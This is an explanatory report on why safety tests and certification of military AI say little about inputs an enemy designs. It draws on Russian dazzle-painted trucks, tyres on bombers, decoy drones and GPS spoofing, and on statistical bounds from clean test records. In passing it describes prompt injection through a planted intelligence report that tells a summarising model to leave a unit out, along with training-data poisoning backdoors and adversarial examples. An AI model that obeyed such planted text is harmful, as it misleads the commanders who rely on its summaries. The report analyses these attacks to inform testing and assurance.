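# Enemy-made inputs and the limits of safety tests for military AI

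## What does a state certify when it certifies a military AI system?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets, navigate, defend against missiles and drones, and summarise intelligence for commanders. Before using such a system in war, a state normally tests it, and a responsible authority then issues a certification, a formal statement that the system meets stated requirements under stated conditions. Commanders rely on the certification when they decide where to use the system. Other governments may also rely on it if the state has promised them that its AI will behave in a certain way.

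In war, the enemy controls part of what a military AI system senses and reads. Armies have long hidden vehicles and sent false messages, but they can now also try to deceive software. A pattern on a truck's roof that would not fool a person may still lead an image-recognition model to mislabel the truck. An *enemy-made input* is anything an AI system senses or reads that an opponent has produced or altered to change what the system does. A system can pass every test its owners set without any evidence that it works correctly on such inputs.

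### What the systems do

Most of these systems use machine learning. To build one that tells trucks from tractors, engineers show a program many labelled pictures and correct it whenever it gets one wrong. These corrections gradually produce a procedure that nobody wrote down. Engineers call the result a model. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a model for images may hold hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, which generally have no straightforward meaning. Testers therefore learn about a model mainly by giving it inputs and observing the outputs.

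On a drone, a model of this kind marks vehicles in the camera image. The marks may only show an operator where to look, or they may steer a weapon. Navigation software estimates a vehicle's position, often from satellite signals such as GPS, and chooses a route. In air defence, software sorts radar tracks into threats and non-threats and may pick which to shoot at, because the crew has only seconds to decide. Some of these uses have already reached the battlefield. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from a Washington think tank, cites reports of basic autonomy guiding drones in Ukraine and of Israel using AI for targeting in Gaza.

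Language models, by contrast, summarise reports or propose plans. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Agent Network, which the US Department of War (the newer name for the Department of Defense) launched in June 2026. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The paper also outlines a planning system that takes a campaign objective, sends questions about supply, strikes and intelligence collection to subordinate programs, and combines their answers into courses of action. A wrong summary or plan causes harm by misleading the person who relies on it. The British Ministry of Defence's department-wide directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers systems ranging from recognition software for surveillance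 to tools that draft courses of action.

### From test to certificate

Testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system are separate jobs. Testing produces data about what the system does under stated conditions. Evaluation judges those data against stated criteria. Richard and colleagues point out that the authority to field a system usually sits outside the test organisation and also weighs military need, cost and schedule. According to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, the US Air Force divides testing into developmental tests, which centre on whether an aircraft is safe to fly, and operational tests, which centre on tactics and how crews will use it. A system that passes every stage still carries no guarantee. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), an introductory guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's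 research laboratory, states explicitly that assurance means only justified confidence.

A military AI system also rarely has just one certificate. An American system may need separate certificates for safety, cybersecurity, working with other forces' equipment and, if it flies, airworthiness. An autonomous weapon needs a further approval. Treating them all as a single statement does little harm, since each depends on the same kind of reasoning.

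Engineers set out that reasoning in an *assurance case*, which has three parts. The claim states what must be true of the system. The evidence is what people have observed about it in trials, simulations, analysis or service. The argument explains why evidence from one setting supports a claim about another. The argument is the easiest part to neglect, because a thick file of results looks convincing without it. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented test practices, mostly from American, British and NATO sources. They concluded that the argument is the weakest part for systems built from AI agents, since a programme can satisfy every procedural requirement and still have no good reason to expect the tested behaviour in the field. They inferred this from descriptions of the methods, without running experiments, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may do better.

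Testers observe one version of a system, under certain conditions, at sampled points and with chosen measures. The *test distribution* is the range of inputs they use and how often each kind occurs. The *operating environment* is the surroundings in which forces use the system, including weather, terrain, signals, data sources and the enemy's actions. A certificate for any tested system always rests on the premise that the test distribution resembles the operating environment closely enough for the results to hold there.

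*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff of the US Department of Defense's AI office, limits its top-level claim to a system "operating within its defined scope". The British directive likewise ties approval to a defined operating domain. Stating this limit is honest, but the difficulty then lies in how the scope is defined. If it excludes enemy action, the certificate can be true and still give a commander very little information about how the system will perform in war. If it includes enemy action, someone has to produce evidence about inputs that an opponent may not have invented yet.

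Even without an enemy, testers can check only a small fraction of the conditions a system might meet. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) puts the possible combinations of conditions for an autonomous system in the range of billions to trillions. Ten weather factors with ten settings each already make ten billion. With ordinary machines, testers fill the gaps by interpolation. An aircraft that handles well at two moderate speeds will normally handle well between them, and testers can predict from physics where the pattern breaks, near the speed of sound. They have no comparable way to predict where a learned model will fail. A very small change in the input can flip the output, and the Department of Defense cautions in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems that failures may be scattered through the whole range of conditions,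 including places where nobody would think to look for an edge case.

### Why an enemy differs from the weather

A *natural shift* is a difference between test and use that nobody arranged, such as new weather or terrain. For example, an autonomous vehicle built for well-marked American roads may have to drive on the left in Britain or on roads with no markings. The Department of Defense gives this example in its guidebook on autonomous systems, alongside an aircraft that navigates by GPS and must now fly in a war where GPS is unavailable. It classes both as changing missions, but the second is usually not a natural shift, because GPS usually disappears in a war when someone jams it.

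*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also groups natural and enemy-made changes together, saying in a single sentence that models drift when data shift, adversaries adapt or the context changes. Kapusta and colleagues treat drift and adversarial threats as separate problems, which seems right, because the remedies differ. Against a natural shift, such as snow, testers can collect data in the new conditions, rerun the trials and expect the results to last for a while. Against an enemy, the results may not last, because the enemy can change its methods once it sees that the old ones have stopped working. Engineers use the term *adaptive attack* for an attack that someone designs after studying the defence it has to beat.

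A failure that is rare by chance can become common when an enemy looks for it. Suppose a recogniser fails on one pattern of markings in a billion. That pattern will almost never appear on a truck by chance, so the system's owners could reasonably accept the flaw if no one were trying to exploit it. But an enemy who finds the pattern can paint it on all its trucks.

Enemies have limits too, since they may never capture the drone or learn which model it runs, and paint meant to fool it has to survive mud and rain. A state can also employ a *red team*, people on its own side who attack the system as an enemy might. American test plans must show performance against enemy threats and countermeasures, according to DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, guidance from the Pentagon's training university for procurement staff. But the plans take those threats from validated intelligence documents,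 so they cover threats that are already known. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook names ten separate weather factors, including humidity and sun angle, but describes the enemy's possible actions only as "a myriad of additional factors". This imbalance seems hard to avoid, because weather records exist for most places and there is no comparable record of what an opponent will think of next.

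### Sensors, documents and data

An enemy can reach an AI system through its sensors, the documents it reads, its training data, and the data it searches for information.

An enemy can attack through the sensors without access to anyone's computer. One way is to change the scene in front of the camera, for instance with camouflage or stick-on patterns that would not confuse a human observer but cause a trained image model to make mistakes. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Another way is *spoofing*, which means sending a false signal that a sensor accepts as real. A counterfeit GPS signal, for example, can lead a drone to misjudge its position by several kilometres. Jamming only drowns out the real signal, and that loss is easy to notice.

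Language models give an enemy a way to attack through documents. An enemy might leave a false report where the other side will collect it, with a sentence inside instructing any program that reads it to leave a certain unit out of the summary. A human analyst would find the sentence odd and probably suspicious. A language model may follow it because, as Richard and colleagues explain, text that such a system retrieves can work both as information and as an instruction. *Prompt injection* is text in material a language model reads that the model then treats as an instruction. A false report with no hidden instruction can also mislead the model, much as it would mislead a person.

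*Data poisoning* means corrupting the data from which a model learns or looks things up. An enemy could slip altered photographs into a public image collection that a contractor later uses for training, so that the model overlooks any vehicle with a particular mark. Dstl warns that a small amount of altered data is enough to plant such a backdoor, and that backdoors are very hard to spot because they act only in very specific circumstances. Dstl also notes in its guide that training data partly express the requirements for a system, so an enemy who alters the photographs also alters the specification. If the test photographs come from the same collection, testers may score the fault as correct behaviour.

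The distinction between documents and reference data is loose. A planted report arrives as a document and becomes reference data once a clerk files it in the database.

### A truck recogniser with a perfect record

In a hypothetical certification test, a small drone carries a camera and a model that marks military trucks. The testers count it as a failure if the model misses a truck or marks anything else as one. They draw 10,000 scenes at random from a test distribution that covers several kinds of terrain, weather, season and flying height, with trucks parked, moving and partly behind trees. No one has altered any of the trucks to mislead the model. The model gets all 10,000 scenes right.

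The authority can now usefully certify that this version of the model, with this camera, has a very low failure rate in scenes like those in the trials. In the assurance case, the claim is that the recogniser will rarely fail in use, and the evidence is 10,000 trials without a failure. The argument connecting them is that the scenes in use will resemble those in the trials, both in kind and in how often each kind occurs. That argument is sound if the drone flies over similar country against an opponent who doesn't know it exists.

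The certificate does not cover trucks that an enemy has painted, covered or marked to fool this recogniser, because the trials included none. It also does not cover the reverse trick, in which the enemy gets the model to classify a bus or an ambulance as a military truck and so draws a strike onto it. Finally, it does not show that the training pictures are free of tampering, since a backdoor that responds to one particular mark would have no effect in 10,000 scenes where the mark never appears.

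Dstl advises assessors to try to make a system misbehave, and adds that if this turns up no negative evidence at all, "we probably haven't looked hard enough". By that standard, 10,000 successes in a row are a reason to keep trying to fool the system, for example by painting the objects it has to recognise.

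## What have armies put in front of each other's machines in recent wars?

Russia and Ukraine have spent years trying to falsify what each other's sensors detect. Outsiders can usually work out from photographs and wreckage what an army did, but finding out whether it worked is much harder. Armies rarely publish their strike records, and in most of the known cases a person was involved at some point between the sensor detecting a target and the weapon being fired, so even a clear mistake may not have been the machine's.

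### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks painted in bold white patterns began circulating on social media. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs on Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks, one with roughly straight zebra stripes and the other with swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres. The paint resembles the "dazzle" scheme that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for warships in 1917, which broke up a ship's outline so that a submarine crew would misjudge its range and course.

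The zebra stripes painted on Russian trucks in Ukraine were probably meant to fool the Hornet, a small American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against supply routes. A Russian military blogger gave this explanation, according to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 report reprinted by Modern Ghana. *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), another France 24 report reprinted by Modern Ghana, puts the Hornet's price at $6,000 and describes the strike videos that Ukrainian units post online. In the videos, the drone flies over an area, a red square appears around a truck, and the drone dives at it. An image-recognition model probably draws the square, so the stripes would have to fool that model.

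Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, explains how zebra stripes on Russian trucks might confuse Ukrainian drone AI in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026). The paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the images in the model's training set. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy adds in Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* that Russian vehicles tend to share the same camouflage and markings, which a model learns along with the vehicle's shape. A model trained only on images of plain green trucks may therefore depend on the green more than its builders realise.

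Anyone who guesses that Ukraine trained its model on photographs of ordinary trucks can reasonably hope that stripes will make a truck harder to recognise. The Russians may know more than that, since volunteers from an organisation that trains Russian drone operators obtained a downed Hornet and wrote a 100-page report on its components. But Modern Ghana does not link that report to the paint, and broad stripes look more like a guess than a pattern designed against a particular model.

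Thermal cameras are the most obvious reason to doubt that the paint works. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones, which detect an engine's heat whatever the paint looks like. Khomenko, in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, relays the same objection from the news outlet Defense Express. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, is less sure that thermal cameras defeat the paint, because it might reduce the heat signature or crews might combine it with thermal camouflage. Whether the paint works would then depend on how a particular drone weighs the images from its two kinds of camera, which outsiders do not know.

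Defense Express also questions the comparison with warships. Dazzle paint worked against people judging distance and movement through optical instruments, and a recognition model does not rely on those measurements. This is a good reason not to treat the paint's use in the First World War as evidence, but it doesn't affect Humphreys's explanation, which is only that striped trucks are unfamiliar.

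Even if the paint works, Humphreys expects it to stop working soon. Ukraine can retrain the model on thousands of pictures of painted trucks, at some risk of new mistakes, and Russia can then change the pattern. In *Zebra Trucks*, Chapple interviewed several experts, including Humphreys, for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty in June 2026, and they expected any vivid pattern to work only briefly. Newdick suggests that Ukraine could even train drones to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

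None of these reports contains a measured effect. One of the Russian bloggers who publicised the paint thought it unlikely to have any effect, but said only combat would tell. Altman (2026) interviewed a drone officer of the First Corps Azov, which says it developed this kind of strike. The interview appeared in *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* on 9 June 2026, about ten days after the first photographs. The officer said that Russia had no effective countermeasure yet, although it was putting up nets and posting people with shotguns every 50 metres along critical roads. The officer was judging all the countermeasures together rather than the paint alone, and had an obvious interest in calling them ineffective.

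Isolating the paint's effect would require comparing how often drones hit striped and plain trucks on the same roads in the same weeks. The strike videos can't replace this comparison, because units choose which ones to post, and a truck the model overlooked is unlikely to appear in any of them.

### Who picks the target

How much the stripes could achieve depends on how much the drones decide for themselves. In June 2025 they decided very little, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group. Neither side was using AI drones at scale. Drones with machine vision could lock onto a target and follow it, but an operator had to choose the target because the drones could not tell one kind of target from another. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years called the technology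 "raw" and said that the cameras on small front-line drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

The Institute also describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks onto an armoured vehicle, turns away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. The Institute does not report that anyone had tricked the drone. Failures like this make deception harder to assess, because a drone that misses a striped truck might have missed a plain one too.

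There were already exceptions in 2025. The Institute mentions a Russian drone, then flying in test groups of two to six, that reportedly selected its own targets and needed no operator's approval to strike. By June 2026 the Azov officer was telling Altman that Ukrainian drones could recognise a type of target and attack it without an operator, although the unit's policy was that a person decides. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, said that strikes are "always authorized by a human". The defence ministry's description in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) sounds more automatic, with operators flying the drone to a designated area before its own computers take over navigation and targeting.

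These accounts can all be true if the machine proposes a target, a person approves it, and the machine flies the last stretch. But the people who gave these accounts have reasons to stress human control. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told France 24 that the precise role of AI in the Hornet remains unclear. In July 2026, UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* still described battlefield drones as flown by remote human operators.

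A person watching the video will easily recognise a striped truck, and will probably notice it sooner than a green one. So if a person approves each strike, the paint has to work earlier, while the software is still searching. One Hornet operator can supervise several drones at once, and may never look closely at a stretch of road where the software has marked nothing. Newdick likewise presumes that the Russians want to avoid detection during the autonomous search and are less concerned with the final dive. The paint could matter most when the drone has lost its radio link, because nobody can then correct the software.

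### Tyres on bombers

Russia had tried something similar with aircraft three years earlier. From about August 2023, satellite images of the Engels-2 air base showed Tu-95 bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. Ukrainian long-range drones had attacked the base many times, and some observers thought the tyres were crude armour.

The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) gives a different explanation. Near the end of their flight, some cruise missiles compare stored images with those from an infrared camera. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow missiles, which use infrared imaging in this phase, and had begun to use a land-attack version of its own Neptune missile with a similar seeker. Russia could not jam these seekers, because they emit nothing and receive no radio signal, but it could change the images they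 captured.

The main evidence that this was the purpose is a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, in September 2024. Moore said that once there are tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone treats this as confirmation from the American military, but the remark supports only the narrower claim that vision models in general tend to have difficulty with such images. Moore did not describe a missile that missed, and a missile that matches stored images may not use the same kind of software as a trained recogniser. When the tyres first appeared, The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* called their efficacy "unknown", and Moore's remark did not establish whether they work against missiles.

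Moore was more interested in how quickly the side using the software can respond. If it notices the tyres and can immediately label new pictures and retrain the model, the trick may not last, but if that work takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day.

Russia also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, next to the real ones, presumably to make a seeker detect an aircraft where there was none. The tyres and the outlines cost almost nothing, so Russia had little reason to wait for proof that either worked.

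### Decoy drones

Decoy drones have a longer record and much better numbers. The November 2024 Associated Press investigation *Operation False Target* traces them to a Russian plan of late 2022 to launch armed drones together with dozens of harmless ones, some stuffed with rags or foam. The armed drones are mostly Shaheds, an Iranian design that Russia builds under the name Geran.

One common decoy is the Parodiya. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, as reported in Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia uses Parodiya decoy drones again during attack on Kyiv Oblast* (2026), it has no warhead and is smaller and cheaper than a Geran. It looks similar to a Geran on radar because it carries a Luneburg lens, a ball of layered material that sends radar waves back towards their source, making a small object appear large. The Gerbera, a foam decoy, carries the same kind of lens.

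Russia's decoy drones deceive Ukrainian radar, and the soldiers who rely on it have only moments to decide whether to shoot. Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian air force spokesman, told the Associated Press that an incoming drone is "just a point on the radar" with a speed, a direction and an altitude. In a sense the radar is working as its makers promised, since something really is flying there. Software that sorted these points in place of a crew would have the same radar data, and more training might not help it much if nothing in that data distinguishes decoys from armed drones.

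Decoys work even on people who know about them. In late 2024 they made up more than half of the drones flying at Ukraine, according to the Associated Press' sources, but Ukraine could not ignore any drone because each might be carrying 50 kilograms of explosive. This may be why the decoys have lasted longer than Humphreys would expect a paint job to last. Ukraine had recorded Parodiya decoys by autumn 2024, and Russia was still launching them in May 2026.

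*December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) uses approximate official counts, which Ukraine began to publish in September 2025, and finds that decoys made up about 40% of Russian drone launches in the last three months of that year. The share could fall to 20% in small, targeted raids. On the night of 5–6 December, when Russia launched 653 drones, more than half were decoys.

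Decoys give the attacker a cost advantage, at least when the defender uses missiles. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) puts the price of a decoy below $10,000 and that of a Western surface-to-air interceptor at between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a decoy spends at least fifty times as much as the attacker. Ukraine has responded with cheap interceptors such as the Sting, a $2,500 drone that may cost less than the decoy it destroys.

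It is harder to tell how much the decoys help the weapons that fly with them. By Anokhin's count, 17% of all drones that Russia launched in December 2025 hit something. On the night of 26–27 December, when 219 of 519 drones were decoys, the figure was 5%. Large raids often go deeper into Ukraine, where fewer drones get through, so the lower rate does not mean that decoys backfire. Anokhin also argues that large raids serve mainly to exhaust air defences so that far more expensive missiles can reach their targets. Drone hit rates do not measure whether that works. Some decoys also carry a live camera that lets Russia locate the air defences that respond to them, so a decoy may be useful even if Ukraine shoots it down cheaply.

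All of these effects are on radars, crews and budgets. Édouard Maurin, who served in a command post at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine and later founded a company that develops decoys, argues that armies should now aim their deceptions at the whole automated chain that senses, classifies and decides. In the example from his own service, the deception worked on people. In January 2025 the command post did not know who held a certain trench, but it knew that the Russians were listening to its radio. Maurin radioed for help, pretending to be inside the trench. Two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker to check, along with an unarmed third person who was apparently a prisoner, and the command post learned that the Russians held the trench.

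Maurin writes that the effect on automated classifiers, by contrast, is "my proposal, not an observed result". He also expects a system trained on confirmed decoys to label a familiar one correctly, so a new decoy may work only for a short time. These admissions are fairly convincing because he develops decoys for a living and has good reason to claim more.

### Dummy soldiers and launchers

The newest cases on the ground also mostly involve deceiving people. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, from 2 December 2026, reports that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found a dummy Kozerog launcher at a Russian position. Russian troops place such dummies in plain view, close to real weapons they have hidden much better. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators search for the gun and may find the dummy first. The brigade's spokesman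 described another case, in which the Russians camouflaged a damaged tank to look like the one that had been firing and kept the working tank in a shelter nearby.

The brigade saw through both tricks, which is presumably why the public knows about them. If a dummy succeeds, the other side may record it as a destroyed launcher. Published cases therefore probably understate how often dummies work, and they give no success rate.

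In *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, Miller (2026) reported in November 2026 that Russia was putting mannequins in trenches. According to the article's summary, Russian AI systems might mistake a mannequin for a soldier and waste ammunition on it, which contradicts the headline. The summary is therefore too confused to be evidence about any particular machine.

Ukraine's defence ministry says that its strike drones can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, according to Euromaidan Press, but it gives no figures. The claim is easy to believe for an outline painted on tarmac, which has no depth or warm engine, but harder to believe for the damaged tank. That is a real tank, so its shape and surface are right, and adding a heat source might be enough to fool the drone.

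### Jamming and false satellite signals

More figures are available for electronic warfare than for the other cases, but they concern weapons with little or no AI. A basic Shahed drone flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, and it relies heavily on satellite signals to get there. Jamming those signals may make it drift off course, while spoofing them may send it steadily to the wrong place.

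Electronic warfare worked well for Ukraine in late 2024. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* cites the Institute for the Study of War for the 45% figure, which covers two months and all forms of electronic warfare. The figure therefore does not show how many drones were misled by false signals and how many were jammed. The Associated Press analysed Ukrainian military briefings from late July 2024 onwards and found that less than 6% of Russian drones hit a discernible target. Most of the others crashed, were brought down by air defences or went off course because of jamming.

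The Russian hit rate then rose steeply, according to Anokhin, from 2.6% of all launches in February 2025 to 15.7% in April and 18.7% in October. With decoys excluded, the rate rose from about 4% to 32%, although the number of armed drones in the earlier months is an estimate.

Anokhin gives several reasons. Russia fitted its drones with 16-element antennas, which can reduce their sensitivity in the direction of a jammer. It also added cameras and modems so that operators could steer around defences during the flight. Many targets were close to the front or the border, which shortened the flights. Anokhin does not estimate how much each of these contributed. The large number of drones was also wearing down the defences.

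A trial on a Russian test range, with no Ukrainian jammers or gunners, would have been little help in predicting any of these monthly rates. The same applies to GPS-guided artillery shells and bombs. They are not AI, and engineers understand their guidance very well, but they reach their tested accuracy only if they receive a genuine signal. An enemy who takes away that signal can make the certified figure irrelevant without finding any fault in the weapon.

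Both sides also study captured equipment. The Russian volunteers who took the Hornet apart said the Ukrainians had obtained and analysed Russian drone detectors, then adapted their drones to radio frequencies that the detectors miss. A Russian blogger adds that the Hornet's control signal is hidden among civilian wifi traffic. The volunteers were criticising the designers of Russia's own jammers, so they may have exaggerated, but their account fits what the Azov officer told Altman about the pace of change. The officer said that GPS may work today and "in a month it doesn't work anymore", and that everything from navigation to control systems can change within three months. He estimated that electronic warfare makes up only about 10% of Russia's effort against drones; the rest includes nets, shotguns and interceptors.

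Because GPS is unreliable, Ukraine's longer-range drones navigate without it. The drone's camera scans roads, rivers and the contours of the land, and its software compares them with satellite images that the crew loaded before launch. According to the defence ministry, this lets the drone work out its position even where GPS is jammed or false. The drone then depends on its camera to navigate as well as to find the truck, and its navigation also depends on how closely the stored images still match the ground.

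## Why does a good test record say little about inputs an enemy chooses?

Like a GPS-guided shell, the truck recogniser performs as tested only if it receives the right kind of input, and we can calculate how much this matters. The model got all 10,000 randomly drawn test scenes right. That is good evidence about other scenes drawn the same way, but it puts almost no limit on how often the model will fail once an enemy decides what the trucks look like.

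### What 10,000 clean trials show

A model with a clean test record can still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails on a fraction q of scenes, it gets all 10,000 independent random scenes in a test right with probability (1 − q)^10,000, which is about 5% when q is 0.0003. A model with a higher failure rate would have a clean record less often than that, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.0003, or three scenes in 10,000.

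For any large number of trials n, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. Nuclear engineers use the same reasoning. Before the Sizewell B power station in Britain opened, testers put its computer-based protection system through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail at most once in 1,000.

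*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the assumptions behind such claims in the international safety standard IEC 61508. The trials must be independent, the testers must be able to recognise every failure, and the distribution of test inputs must be the same as the distribution of inputs in use. A nuclear plant can come fairly close to meeting this last condition, because engineers can estimate how often a pump fails or a pipe leaks, and these faults are not chosen to produce the emergency that the software handles worst.

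Testers usually measure a learned model on pictures that they kept back from training. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, points out that those pictures almost always come from the same collection as the training pictures. The results may therefore not reflect the failure rate that matters, which is the rate where people use the model. Lohn found it somewhat reassuring that, in his experiments, performance fell only gradually as the inputs became less like the training data, so a good test record may keep some of its value in unfamiliar weather. But he was measuring the effect of drifting inputs, and an enemy can choose the inputs that do the most damage.

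### Average and worst case

The failure rate q is an average of the model's failure rates on each kind of scene, weighted by how often that kind occurs in the test distribution. A kind of scene that hardly ever occurs therefore adds very little to q, even if the model gets it wrong every time.

Suppose a pattern of markings appears by chance on one truck in ten million, and the model misses every truck that carries it. The pattern adds only 0.0000001 to the average failure rate, far less than the 0.0003 that the test could rule out. It has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in 10,000 trials, and testers would need about 30 million scenes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the enemy finds the pattern and paints it on all its trucks, the model will miss every one, even though the certified bound was correct for the distribution that the testers used.

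The failure rate that matters in war is therefore the highest one over all the inputs the enemy can produce. Real results may be better, because the enemy must first find an input that causes a failure and may not have time to paint every truck. But a good test record gives no reason to expect that highest rate to be low. The philosopher David Danks notes in an essay for IEEE Spectrum that armies most want to send machines to places the other side controls. In those places, the enemy has the most control over what the machines sense.

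*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a study from the AI company DeepMind, measured how much the choice of inputs can affect how often a system fails. The team trained software to keep a simulated human body standing. With random starting positions, the body fell about once in 110,000 attempts. The team then trained a second program to predict which starting positions were dangerous, using records of falls from earlier, clumsier versions of the software. When this program picked the starting positions, the team found a fall after about 33 attempts. Both figures are medians over five trained versions. In a driving simulator, the same method reduced the number of attempts needed to find a crash from about 1,000 to five.

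The program drew many positions from the same distribution as the random test and tried the one that looked most likely to cause a failure. Choosing among these positions was enough to make failures about 3,000 times easier to find. Uesato and colleagues had the full training history of the software they were attacking, which an enemy would usually lack. But an enemy can also build inputs that the test distribution does not contain.

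### How far a test result can be stretched

Between an enemy that changes nothing and an enemy that chooses everything, there is a case in which the test record still gives some protection. Suppose that no kind of input is more than k times as frequent in war as in the test. Each kind then adds at most k times as much to the failure rate in war as it added in the test, so the same holds for the total:

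failure rate in war ≤ k × failure rate in the test

For the truck recogniser, the tested bound is 0.0003. If k is 10, the bound in war is 0.003, which a commander may well accept. If k is 1,000, the bound is 0.3, so the model might fail in up to 30% of encounters. If k is above about 3,300, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless, because no failure rate can be higher than 1.

In Bishop and Povyakalo's account, when the inputs in use differ from those in the test, only N/k of the N tests remain relevant. If k is 1,000, the 10,000 trials provide about as much evidence as ten, which is too few for most people to certify a weapon.

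If the pattern normally occurs on one truck in ten million and the enemy paints it on every truck, k is ten million. If the enemy paints it on only one truck in 1,000, k is still 10,000, but a better bound is available. Even if the model misses every painted truck, its failure rate rises by only about 0.001, provided that the other trucks still look like those in the test. An authority that knew how many trucks the enemy would alter could therefore give a useful guarantee, but the enemy decides that number and can change it overnight.

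For some inputs, no k exists. A pattern that appears once in ten million scenes is still part of the test distribution, even though the testers will probably never draw it. But if the testers used only photographs of plain green trucks, zebra stripes may not be part of the distribution at all. Their test frequency is then zero, and multiplying zero by any k still gives zero, so no k can account for even one striped truck on a road in Ukraine.

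Bishop and Povyakalo propose extra tests on rare classes of input as a remedy. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes, one of which gets only six tests. If that class turns out to make up about 10% of real use instead of 0.2%, the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.001 to about 0.04. With 300 more tests on the neglected class, it rises to only about 0.002. This is a sensible improvement that needs relatively few extra tests, and it would work for rare inputs such as snow or trucks parked under trees.

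Adding a class to the test works less well for paint. Testers could add a class of painted trucks and measure the average result across 300 patterns, but the enemy can choose a pattern on which the system does much worse than that average. Splitting the class into narrower ones leaves the same problem within each.

### Why a small change can fool a model

This matters because learned models have inputs on which they fail badly, as two research groups showed independently in 2013. Christian Szegedy, Battista Biggio and their colleagues changed images so slightly that a person would often not notice, and the models mislabeled them.

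One explanation is that a model adds up many small contributions. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If someone changes each number slightly at random, about half of the changes push the model's score up and half push it down, so they mostly cancel. If every change pushes the score in the same direction, none of them cancel, and in a simple model that gives each number equal weight, the score moves about 55 times as far as it typically does under random changes of the same size. Random testing rarely finds such inputs, partly because thousands of small random changes almost never all push the score in the same direction.

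Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied the problem in an artificial setting where they knew the right answer for every input. They drew random points from two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and trained a neural network to tell which sphere each point came from. After training on 50 million points, the network classified 20 million new ones without an error. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate on such points was at most about one in seven million.

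The researchers then searched for errors on the spheres themselves, where every point is a legitimate input, and found some close to ordinary points. The average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error they found was 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

This happens because nearly all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever way one draws the equator. Even if all of a model's errors sit together around one pole and make up only 1% of the surface, the patch they form has to reach almost to the equator, so it comes near most other points. Gilmer and colleagues proved that no other arrangement keeps errors farther away on average. By their formula, if a model has a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is no more than about 0.10. Cutting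 the error rate to one in ten million raises this limit only to about 0.23, so better average performance adds very little safety against someone who searches for errors.

Ordinary training may even make the worst case worse. It optimizes average performance, which is also what a random test measures. The researchers started a simpler network from settings at which it made no errors, then trained it further in the usual way. Its average score on the test data improved, but adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 training steps.

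### Are the weak points unavoidable?

The result about spheres applies only to models that make some errors. With enough data, the simpler network reached a perfect solution that had no adversarial examples, so Gilmer and colleagues did not show that every classifier must have them.

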